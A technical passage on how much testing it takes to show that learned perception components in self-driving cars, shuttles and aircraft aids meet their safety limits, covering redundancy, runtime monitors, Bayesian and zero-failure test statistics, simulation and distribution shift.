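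Mobileye has adapted majority voting to questions with more than two possible answers. A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake, but three subsystems may give three different answers about where the lane runs. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, therefore give the subsystems different roles. A primary system predicts the lane, a guardian checks that prediction, and if the guardian rejects it, the car uses the prediction of a fallback system. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails independently once in 1,000 hours, the combination fails at most about three times in a million hours.

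All these results depend on c, which can be very large. If each subsystem makes one error of each kind in 77,000 hours, and 10% of those errors have a cause that affects all three subsystems, c is about 7,700 rather than 1. The complete system would then make a dangerous error roughly once in 390,000 hours, about 2,600 times as often as the goal allows. To meet the goal despite the common cause, each subsystem could make only one error of each kind in 200 million hours, which would eliminate most of the saving in test data.

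Separate tests would probably not reveal the problem. In 100,000 hours, each subsystem would miss a danger about 1.3 times, and all three would miss the same danger 0.13 times on average, so testers who saw no shared miss would learn very little about c. Showing by testing alone that shared errors are rare enough takes about as much driving as testing the whole system, which the argument was meant to avoid.

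Gottschalk and colleagues calculate this separately and reach a similar conclusion. For a limit based on German road deaths, using two independent networks would reduce the test data needed by a factor of about 28,700. But if the correlation between the networks were 0.60, testing them separately would take more data than testing them as a pair.

The physical argument for using different sensors is much stronger than the argument from separate training, but it covers only the causes that someone has listed. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults, in which the software uses the wrong direction for where a sensor is pointing. Each sensor still appears healthy, but their measurements no longer line up. Other faults combine, such as when wear inside a sensor coincides with bad weather, and detectors built to find single faults may miss them. Mobileye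 nonetheless calculates the probability of missing a critical object by multiplying the probabilities for its camera subsystem and its radar and lidar subsystem, and on that basis validates each against a much less demanding target. A manufacturer doing this should state how large a c its data can exclude and add an allowance for shared causes to the product.

Redundancy doesn't automatically relax the development requirements either. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives without supervision in some conditions, switches to a safe fallback path if at least two sensor channels indicate a violation of safety limits. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) discusses such designs and notes that ISO 26262 permits a lower integrity grade for a channel only if each channel meets the safety requirement by itself. A channel that can trigger the fallback only when another channel agrees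 does not meet this condition, so it keeps its original grade.

### Errors that come with a warning

A system can catch errors with a second channel or by having the component report how uncertain its output is. If the component misses ten pedestrians in 1,000 but marks nine of those ten outputs as unreliable, the car can slow down or hand over to another system in those nine cases, and only one miss goes unnoticed. Safety then depends on the rate of wrong outputs without a warning, which can be far below the overall error rate.

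Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, put this into an equation that also allows for use outside the intended conditions:

unflagged failure rate ≤ t · (1 − o − d) + o · (1 − g)

- t is the failure rate within the intended conditions, taken from the cautious end of the test result.
- o is the share of use that falls outside those conditions.
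- d is the share of failures within the conditions that the component flags.
- g is the share of use outside the conditions that the system recognises as such.

Outside the intended conditions, Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything it wasn't designed for. (An exact version of the first term would be t · (1 − o)(1 − d), but the difference is negligible here.)

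Kläs and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. It is allowed to miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. With no other considerations, t can be 0.2%. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, the network must then have fewer than 149 misses, because they require 99.99% confidence that the limit is met.

Next they estimate that 0.05% of use falls outside the intended conditions, perhaps because the car has crossed into France or the signs have a new design. They subtract this share from the limit, which leaves 0.15% for t. Then they add an uncertainty estimate. In a test it flags 85 of about 200 failures, or 42%, but a sample this small supports a claim of only 30% at the required confidence, which raises the limit on t to 0.21%. Finally, they assume that half of the use outside the conditions takes place abroad and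 that satellite positioning detects 99% of it. This makes g 0.495 and raises the limit on t to 0.25%.

Wrong labels in the test data reduce these limits again. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, each may hide a failure, so the whole 0.1% has to come off:

| Taken into account | Limit on t | Limit on t with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Plus use outside the conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
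| Plus warnings for 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Plus satellite positioning | 0.25% | 0.15% |

In this example, correcting the labels would help more than the uncertainty estimate does, but better warnings could change that. A component that provably flagged 90% of its failures could be allowed to miss almost 1.8% of signs, nearly nine times the original limit.

Under this equation, undetected use outside the network's conditions also limits safety, however much the network improves. If such use rose from 0.05% to 0.2%, even a network that never failed within its conditions would only just meet the target. For the shuttle's pedestrian detector, the share of undetected use outside the conditions would have to be below one in 200,000. Kläs and colleagues rely partly on expert judgement to estimate this share, and few experts could defend an estimate that small.

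Unlike satellite positioning, general detectors of unfamiliar inputs have an effect that testers can't measure. Testers can find out how often such a detector rejects normal images, but not what share of all possible abnormal ones it catches. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence and leaving them out of the calculation. This is sound advice, because developers could otherwise use a high score on a few invented disturbances to justify a much looser error limit.

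### What false warnings cost

The equation has no term for warnings about correct outputs. A component that flagged every image would satisfy it perfectly and be useless. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore score runtime monitors, such as the guard that rejected unreliable images in the TaxiNet study, on three measures. In their simplest form, these are shares of all images:

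- **Safety gain:** the output is wrong and the monitor rejects it.
- **Residual hazard:** the output is wrong and the monitor accepts it.
- **Availability cost:** the output is right and the monitor rejects it.

The first two add up to the component's error rate. In the general form, Guerin and colleagues compare what happens to the whole system with and without the monitor, which can lead to a very different assessment.

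In 53 simulated runs, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars in front of a car with an emergency brake, while smoke, rain, sun flare and other effects disturbed the camera images. The monitor rejected images with too little contrast and detections that appeared too suddenly. Counted by image, it caught about three quarters of the errors and wrongly rejected only 6.5% of images. However, it prevented half of the accidents and reduced the car's availability by 80%.

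The gap arises because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. If a monitor has an independent 6.5% chance of wrongly rejecting each image, a car that brakes at every rejection has a 50% chance of stopping within about ten images, which is less than a second at typical frame rates. Designers can require several rejections in a row before the car brakes, but the car then reacts later to real errors.

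### Images unlike the training data

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Under the paper's strict definition of a correct detection, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The paper tests three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range the system was designed for. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation and two other properties with those of the training images. The third looks for unusual values inside the network.

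Dividing their results by the number of wrong and correct images gives the detection and false-rejection rates:

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The three monitors together caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% of all images. Only the monitor inside the network was clearly better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

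They then disturbed the images with blur, fog, noise and extra brightness, which is the situation that the image-property monitor is meant for:

| Disturbance | Network wrong | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | almost 100% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% |

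The monitor reliably detects strong disturbances, but it can't predict which disturbed images the network will get wrong. Dario and colleagues accept the many rejections because such images are rare in practice. This is reasonable for heavy noise, where the network is nearly always wrong. But in heavy fog, the network is still right on seven images out of ten, and the monitor rejects nearly all of them. In medium blur, the monitor rejects correct outputs more often than wrong ones.

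The monitor inside the network did worse with heavy noise, rejecting only 6% of the wrong outputs. It examines the runways the network has detected, so it probably had little to examine when noise hid the runway completely. An error limit that relied on the monitor's performance in clear images would fail in heavy noise, when the monitor is most needed.

### When stopping is dangerous

A rejection is harmless only if the system can then reach a safe state. A car that brakes hard unnecessarily at high speed may be hit from behind, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that has lost its position and must choose a landing zone from a camera image. A monitor re-examines each candidate zone at higher resolution and rejects it if it seems to contain a road or a building. If no candidate remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it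 is.

The monitor removed four fifths of the hazard when scored on candidate landing zones, but only a third when scored on where the drone would finally land, because rejecting a good zone could leave no better option than the parachute. For some images, the monitor made the landing more dangerous.

Results are better if the fallback keeps the vehicle moving sensibly. *SafetyNet* (2021) adds a rule-based layer to a learned driving system. The layer replaces any planned path that would leave the road, come too close to another road user or require impossible steering. In simulation it reduced collisions by 95% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. This drawback is far smaller than the loss of availability in the pedestrian simulation, although the two studies measured different things.

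*The Safety Shell* (2023) combines several complete driving channels. Where possible, it switches to another channel that can continue the journey, and it uses an emergency escape path as late and as rarely as it can. In simulation, the three-channel version was safer than all the two-channel designs tested. But the design depends on a sufficiently capable fallback, so the fallback needs its own error limit. For example, if low sun blinds the main system's camera and triggers a switch, a fallback that uses the same camera may fail too.

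## How much testing does it take to show a low error rate?

The aircraft braking aid may miss at most one no-entry sign in 5,000, and its developers have to show that it meets this limit. The simplest way is to try it on n independent approaches to a sign and accept it only if it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, it gets through one approach with probability 1 − p and through all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developers choose n so that an aid exactly at the limit would pass with a probability of no more than α:

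(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, so n ≥ ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and n is very close to 3/p when p is small. With p = 2 × 10⁻⁴, n is 14,978, so the aid has to detect the sign on about 15,000 approaches in a row.

The formula works for hours as well as approaches. Showing that the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is met requires 30 million hours without a death. One vehicle driving day and night would take 3,400 years to drive that long. The town's 100 shuttles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would take 75 years.

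Raising the confidence to 99% increases the total only to 4.6/p. ISO 21448 uses the same formula in its emergency-brake example but sets no minimum confidence level. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the example uses 67% confidence, which requires only 1.1/p. A brake exactly at the limit would then pass the test one time in three.

In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) apply the formula to software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. At 95% confidence, about 60 under-age faces are enough to show that the software lets through fewer than one minor in 20, and 1,500 are enough for one in 500. They set the age threshold after the test, just above the highest estimate for any minor, so the software always passes. They then judge it by how many adults would need a shop assistant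 to check their age. In a simulation with 1,500 minors, the threshold was 25.1 years, and 23% of adults aged 18 to 50 needed a check.

They warn that setting the threshold afterwards could make the software look too reliable. This does not happen if the faces are independent and come from a single population. The threshold is then too low only if none of the n minors belongs to the share p with the highest estimates, which again has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. But the example shows why a failure-free test for misses means little by itself, since a detector that reports a pedestrian in every image would also pass.

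### What one failure costs

Many good components would fail a test that allows no errors. An aid that misses one sign in 10,000, half the permitted rate, would fail 78% of the time. Even an aid with a tenth of the permitted rate would fail 26% of the time.

Testers can plan for some failures instead. If they allow k failures, they need enough approaches that an aid exactly at the limit would have k or fewer only 5% of the time. Let λ = n · p, the number of failures to expect at the limit. For rare failures, the Poisson distribution gives the condition:

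Σ e^(−λ) · λⁱ ÷ i! ≤ 0.05, for i from 0 to k

| Failures allowed | λ | Approaches for a limit of 1 in 5,000 | Hours for a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 15,000 | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 23,700 | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 31,500 | 63 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 84,800 | 170 million |

Allowing one failure makes the test 58% longer than allowing none, and allowing ten makes it almost six times as long. But an aid with half the permitted failure rate passes the test that allows ten failures 77% of the time, compared with 22% for the test that allows none.

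Testers have to choose k before they start. Suppose they plan a failure-free test, see one failure, and extend the test to 23,700 approaches as if they had always meant to allow one. An aid exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Each further extension would raise it again. Sequential tests avoid this by including the stopping rules in the plan, so testers can check the results as they go. But *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* calculates that at 99% confidence, a common sequential test can require less testing than the failure-free minimum only if testers accept a more than 92% chance that a good system will fail the test.

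After a failure, developers usually want to correct the fault. For a learned component this means retraining, which can change its output for any input, so the count must restart at zero. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, think it is probably infeasible to support a claim about a new version with data from earlier ones, because it is so hard to explain how such a component works.

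### Limits that tolerate errors

The network inside the braking aid may miss the sign in one image out of ten. A test on single images will therefore contain plenty of misses, and the testers have to measure their rate precisely enough. Pai allows a tolerance ε of 0.012, half the gap between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the highest acceptable rate of 0.124. The probability δ that the measured rate is further than this from the true one must be at most 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent measurements, then gives the number of images:

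n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ 2ε² = ln(2,000) ÷ (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 images

Pai describes this as a pessimistic worst case and suggests the normal approximation as an alternative. If m is the miss rate and z is 3.29, the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds in either direction with probability 0.001, then:

n ≈ z² · m(1 − m) ÷ ε² = 3.29² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.012², or about 6,800 images

Hoeffding's inequality requires almost four times as many images, mainly because it has to hold for every possible miss rate, including 50%, where results vary most. At that rate m(1 − m) is 0.25 instead of 0.09, which accounts for a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because Hoeffding's inequality gives a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of a large deviation, whereas the bell curve estimates that probability. The estimate is good here because 6,800 images would contain about 680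 misses. It becomes unreliable when testers expect only a handful of errors, and they should then use the Poisson or binomial distribution.

Pai's tolerance and bound are also demanding. If the network missed the sign in exactly 10% of test images, about 550 images would be enough for 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below 0.124.

All these figures assume independent images. At 12 images per approach, 26,393 video frames come from about 2,200 approaches. If the network always gets all 12 right or all 12 wrong, the frames contain no more information than 2,200 single images, far fewer than even the normal approximation requires. A system at the limit of one missed sign in 5,000 would miss 0.4 signs on average in that many approaches, so the test would show very little about whether the system meets its safety objective. To test that objective, the developers need the 15,000 separate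 approaches, which contain 180,000 frames.

Real detectors make errors in clusters. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a system for tracking pedestrians in video that missed 24% of pedestrians in an average frame and missed 22% of pedestrians for most of the time they were in view. If its misses had been independent from frame to frame, it would have missed very few people for that long.

### Limits too low to test

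In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. To see one failure, testers would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. The equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

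Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers remove faults. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six faults. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and they would wait an average of 340,000 years for the last one to appear.

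The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time, which helps if the system rarely receives an input. At a tenth of a second per test, a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing. But a flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second and usually needs most of its computer's capacity to process them, so its tests can't run much faster. For a learned detector, a data centre can process recorded images very quickly, but somebody has to record them first.

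Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warned that the dependability requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. A record without failures does little to show that such requirements are met. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t hours. To put the probability of failure in the next hour at one in a billion, testers would need a billion hours without a failure.

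In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. They used a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022). To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

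Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If they really caused 20% fewer deaths per mile, testers would need about 5 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that they were safer at all. The same 100 cars would need almost 230 years to drive that far.

These calculations assume a constant death rate, independent miles and unchanged software. A small test fleet can't drive far enough to prove safety before release, but a commercial service can. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles almost equal the distance required if no deaths occur, although the company drove them after release and with many versions of its software.

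Testing can demonstrate less strict limits. For example, the SIL 4 limit of one failure in 10,000 demands needs 30,000 failure-free tests at 95% confidence. Daniels and Tudor note that, according to IEC 61508 itself, statistical testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This is a good reason to treat 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹ as different problems. Most limits for single learned components in earlier examples are much closer to 10⁻⁴.

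### Counting earlier evidence

Developers usually know something about a component before its final test, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. They first state how likely they consider each possible failure rate, which gives a prior distribution, and then update this distribution with the test results.

The choice of prior can reduce the testing required without adding any evidence. A prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely requires 3.0/p failure-free hours for 95% confidence, the same as the standard formula. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice when nothing is known about the rate beforehand, gives more weight to rates near zero and requires only 1.9/p hours, 36% less. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* recommends treating all rates as equally likely until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge into a prior.

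Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the experts. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced the approach. An expert might say only, "I am 90% sure that the aid misses no more than one sign in 50,000." Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test. It places the 90% at exactly one in 50,000, the worst rate that the statement allows. It places the other 10% just above the limit of one in 5,000, where an unacceptable aid has the best chance of passing. After n failure-free approaches:

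confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

θ is the expert's initial confidence, ε is the better rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and b is the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The table shows how many approaches the aid then needs:

| Initial confidence that it misses at most 1 sign in 50,000 | Failure-free approaches for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28,600 |
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 75% | 10,300 |
| 90% | 4,200 |
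| 95% | 0 |

The standard test needs 15,000 approaches, so earlier evidence greatly reduces the testing needed only if it is already strong. A sceptical expert would ask for more testing than the standard formula requires. The 95% figure also means different things in the two methods. In the standard test, it limits how often an unacceptable aid would pass, while in the Bayesian method it is the probability that this particular aid meets its limit.

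Bloomfield and colleagues compare initial confidence levels of 10% and 90% for self-driving cars and conclude that high initial confidence could make the necessary testing feasible. But 90% is hard to justify for a learned detector, which lacks the checked specification or proof that an expert can point to for ordinary software. Its developers would have to rely mainly on other tests, and they would be overconfident if they counted the same images as both earlier evidence and test results.

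### When tests may be correlated

The formulas so far treat the tests as independent, but testers can rarely be certain of this. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes this doubt in the calculation. Its model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that one failure follows another. When dependence is strongest, all tests have the same result. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 would then pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999, so a million successes would be no more informative than one.

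In practice, the tests might all be too easy, or the software that checks the answers might overlook failures. Suppose the expert is still 90% sure that the aid misses at most one sign in 50,000, but believes there is a small chance that the tests are positively correlated. The worst case consistent with these beliefs gives the following confidence that the aid meets its limit:

| Failure-free approaches | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt | 5% doubt |
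|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| 20,000 | over 99% | 98% | 92% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 92% | 71% |
| 200,000 | almost 100% | 62% | 25% |

With 5% doubt, confidence never rises above 93%, so the expert can't reach 95% however many tests succeed. After about 11,000 approaches, further successes *reduce* confidence. An aid that misses one sign in 50,000 would miss about four in 200,000 approaches, so a perfect record suggests something is wrong with the test.

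This is a worst case that an expert with more detailed knowledge could rule out. If the aid might be completely free of faults, confidence would level off instead of falling. Salako and Zhao consider that possible for a simple nuclear protection system, but not for the software of a self-driving car. For a learned component, the better remedy is to reduce the doubt before the long test. Testers can draw approaches from many airports, days and cameras, and they can check that the test records errors by adding images they know the network gets wrong.

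Salako and Zhao show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a few isolated failures can also help, because they rule out the extreme case in which every test has the same result. Confidence can then approach certainty with enough successes, although each failure greatly increases the number required. But if the expert is initially at least as confident in correlation as in the component, the worst-case confidence stays at zero despite isolated failures, however long the test continues.

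### Splitting a rare harm into commoner events

Testers need 30 million hours for the EU limit because they are waiting for deaths, which are extremely rare. The events that lead to deaths are much more common, and testers can measure those instead. One method in ISO 21448 uses the fact that most dangerous behaviour harms nobody. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* gives the formula:

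limit on the behaviour = limit on the harm ÷ (P(exposed) × P(not controllable) × P(severe))

Suppose a car sometimes brakes hard for no reason. Another vehicle is close behind one time in ten, its driver then fails to stop in time one time in five, and one in ten of the resulting collisions causes a serious injury. One false braking in 500 therefore causes a serious injury, so the limit on false braking is 500 times the limit on serious injuries, and the test can be 500 times shorter.

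Engineers can also split the dangerous behaviour itself into a triggering event and the probability that the system responds wrongly. The shuttle's detector, for example, may cause at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour. A failure-free test for collisions would take 60 million hours, or 150 years for the whole fleet. But a collision happens only if the detector misses someone who is in the shuttle's path and can't get clear, so the testers can proceed in three steps (the counts are invented):

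1. They count how often someone would be hit if the shuttle didn't brake. In 5,000 hours this happens 50 times. With 97.5% confidence, the true rate is at most 0.0132 per hour.
2. They divide the collision limit by this rate. The detector may miss at most 3.8 pedestrians in a million.
3. They test the detector on pedestrians of all kinds. To show this miss rate with 97.5% confidence, they need about 970,000 pedestrians and no misses.

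Both estimates hold with at least 95% confidence, because the probability that either is wrong is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. If a shuttle passes 50 pedestrians an hour, the test takes about 19,400 hours of driving, which the fleet can complete in 18 days.

Almost all of this saving depends on the assumption that the detector misses people who step into the road no more often than it misses everyone else. Someone who runs out from behind a van is in view for a much shorter time. If the detector missed such people ten times as often, the shuttles could have ten times the permitted number of collisions, and the test on all pedestrians would not reveal it. A limit of 3.8 in a million also leaves almost no room for wrong labels. Splitting the harm avoids an impossible amount of driving, but testers then have to check both the miss rate for people who step into the road and the accuracy of the labels.

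For false emergency braking, researchers have proposed counting the software's false predictions of a collision, which are more common than false braking, and multiplying by the probability that such a prediction makes the car brake. Recordings from an older system could supply this probability, but only if that system makes the same mix of false predictions as the new one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* found no established way to correct for differences between the systems.

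Near misses are another kind of precursor. The same paper describes work by Åsljung and colleagues, who measured how close cars came to a collision in ordinary driving and used the most extreme values to estimate how often cars would collide. The estimates agreed with accident statistics and required far less driving than a failure-free test, but they varied considerably depending on how closeness was measured.

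### Simulating rare events

Simulation lets engineers create rare conditions as often as they like. Suppose low sun shines from directly behind the sign on one approach in 1,000, and the braking aid misses the sign on 1% of those approaches but never otherwise. Its failure rate is then one in 100,000. If engineers simulated low sun only as often as it really occurs, they would need 10 million runs to see about 100 failures.

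With importance sampling, they simulate low sun in half of the runs and correct for this afterwards. Each failure in low sun receives a weight equal to its real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, or 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. In 20,000 runs, 10,000 have low sun and about 100 of these end in failure:

estimated failure rate = 100 × 0.002 ÷ 20,000 = 10⁻⁵

The engineers get the same answer, with about the same precision, from one five-hundredth of the runs.

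The estimate also depends on the assumed frequency of low sun. If low sun actually occurs on one approach in 200, the true failure rate is five times the estimate, and extra runs will not correct the error. The simulated images must also affect the network as real ones do. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* concludes that current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are too inaccurate to replace road tests completely, since even small differences can change the outcome considerably. Testers can replay real recordings instead when only the software has changed, but a new camera or mounting position can make the old recordings unsuitable.

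Engineers must also choose which values to simulate. If they test the sun at 5 and 10 degrees above the horizon, they assume that nothing unexpected happens at 7 degrees. The paper cites evidence that such an assumption does not hold in general.

A few hundred real tests can check part of a simulation. If the aid really fails on 1% of approaches in low sun, 300 real approaches in those conditions should include about three failures. If its true failure rate there is 5%, there should be about 15, and the engineers would know that their simulation was too optimistic. They could not learn this from 300 ordinary approaches, which would probably include no low sun. But they can make this comparison only for conditions they have thought of. If wet tarmac also produced a glare that hid the sign, and nobody had included it in the simulation, the estimate would still be one in 100,000.

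## Does an error rate measured in tests hold in use?

Tests on real images, like simulations, can give a wrong estimate of the error rate in use. The rate depends on the mix of conditions, as the detector in two cities showed, and the mix in a test often differs from the mix in use.

Suppose developers test a pedestrian detector on 20,000 pedestrians, most of whom they recorded during working hours. The shuttles then run until late on winter evenings (the figures are invented):

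| | Miss rate | Share of test | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1% | 95% | 60% |
| Night | 2% | 5% | 40% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **0.195%** | **0.86%** |

The test figure of 0.195% is correct and just below a limit of 0.2%. In use, the same detector misses more than four times as many pedestrians as the limit allows. A larger test with the same mix would only make the test figure more precise.

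### Reweighting the test results

If the developers know how often each condition occurs in use, they can correct the figure without new recordings, using the same kind of weight as in importance sampling:

r(x) = share of condition x in use ÷ share of condition x in the test

estimated error rate in use = (1/n) × Σ r(xᵢ) · e(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of test results, and e is 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right. Each night result has a weight of 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8, and each day result has a weight of 0.60 ÷ 0.95 = 0.63. The detector missed 19 pedestrians by day and 20 at night, so the estimate is (19 × 0.63 + 20 × 8) ÷ 20,000, or 0.86%.

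The corrected estimate depends almost entirely on the 20 misses at night. By chance, that number could have been 11 or 29, and the estimate would then have been 0.5% or 1.2%.

Reweighting can't correct for conditions that the test never included. If 1% of use is in snow and the test set has no snow, there are no snow results to reweight. The developers can say only that the true miss rate is between 0.85%, if the detector finds everyone in snow, and 1.85%, if it finds nobody. Reweighting also assumes that the miss rate within each condition is the same in the test as in use. If the night recordings came from well-lit streets and the shuttles also serve unlit ones, "night" is too broad a category, and the corrected figure is still too low.

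### Estimating the error rate cell by cell

Dong and colleagues replace broad conditions like day and night with very small regions of the input space, which they call cells. Their main example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to sort points on a square into two classes. The model has four steps:

1. Divide the square into cells smaller than the shortest distance between two known points of different classes. All points in a cell should then have the same true label.
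2. Estimate how often each cell occurs in use, by placing a smooth bump over every recorded point and adding up the bumps.
3. Draw random points within each cell and count how many the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products:

error rate = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of that cell the network gets wrong. Dong and colleagues applied the model to the Siemens points and to two artificial data sets of the same kind:

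| Data | Cells | Error on ordinary test set | Average over all cells | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

Weighting by use raises the estimated error rate on the Siemens points from 0.30% to 0.49%, because most errors occur near the border between the classes, where points are also most common.

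All three weighted estimates are well below the ordinary test error, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse data. This is suspicious because the model assumes that the data represent actual use, in which case the ordinary test error already estimates the same quantity. The treatment of empty cells may explain part of the gap. When a cell contains no labelled point, the model treats the network's own majority answer as correct, so a cell where the network is always wrong is counted as free of errors. The gap is largest for the sparse data, where empty cells should be most common. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that using the majority answer is a strong assumption wherever the network performs very badly.

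They also report that the error rate for the Siemens points is below 0.4899% with 97.5% confidence, which is barely above the estimate. But their formula gives about 0.9% for the variance they list, so a developer should not use the lower figure to claim that a component meets its limit.

The method can't cover every cell when the inputs are images. Each of the underwater robot's camera images has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 numbers. Splitting each number's range in two would create 2^196,608 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to eight numbers, estimate how often images occur in this smaller space, and test the network on slightly altered versions of a random selection of recorded images. This makes the calculation feasible, but it tests the network only on images close to recorded ones. Like reweighting, it can't show how the network performs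 in snow if none of the recorded images include it.

Dong and colleagues used the method to compare ordinary training with adversarial training, which adds deliberately disturbed images to the training data. Adversarial training lowered the underwater robot's estimated error rate. But it reduced the standard detection score of a wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign from 0.98 to about 0.81 on test images. They warn that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness.

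Dong and colleagues describe several problems that remain unsolved for images. Nobody knows how to learn the distribution of inputs accurately from such sparse data, or how to find the true label of an input that no person has labelled. It is also unclear how inputs vary within a small region, and errors there may be so rare that finding them takes a great deal of computing. Testers can examine only a few of an enormous number of regions, and choosing them without bias is hard. Dong and colleagues expect these problems to be easier for self-driving cars, which have millions of miles of recorded data.

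### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction limits errors without a model of the input space. Instead of a single answer, the component gives a set or range of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian, and the developers want a range that is right 99% of the time:

1. They run the network on 999 new images for which they know the true distance, and record the size of each error.
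2. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 990th, which is 99% of 999 + 1. Say it is 1.4 metres.
3. In use, they report every estimate as a range of plus or minus 1.4 metres.

The braking software can then assume that the pedestrian is at the near end of the range. The guarantee holds for any network, because an inaccurate network gets a wider range. It requires only that the new image be exchangeable with the 999 earlier ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 99% probability of being among the smallest 990.

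The 99% is an average over all inputs. If 5% of the images were taken at night, the range could be right for every pedestrian by day and for only 80% at night, and the average would still be 99%. If night makes up 40% of use, the range is right only 92% of the time and fails eight times as often as the developers intended.

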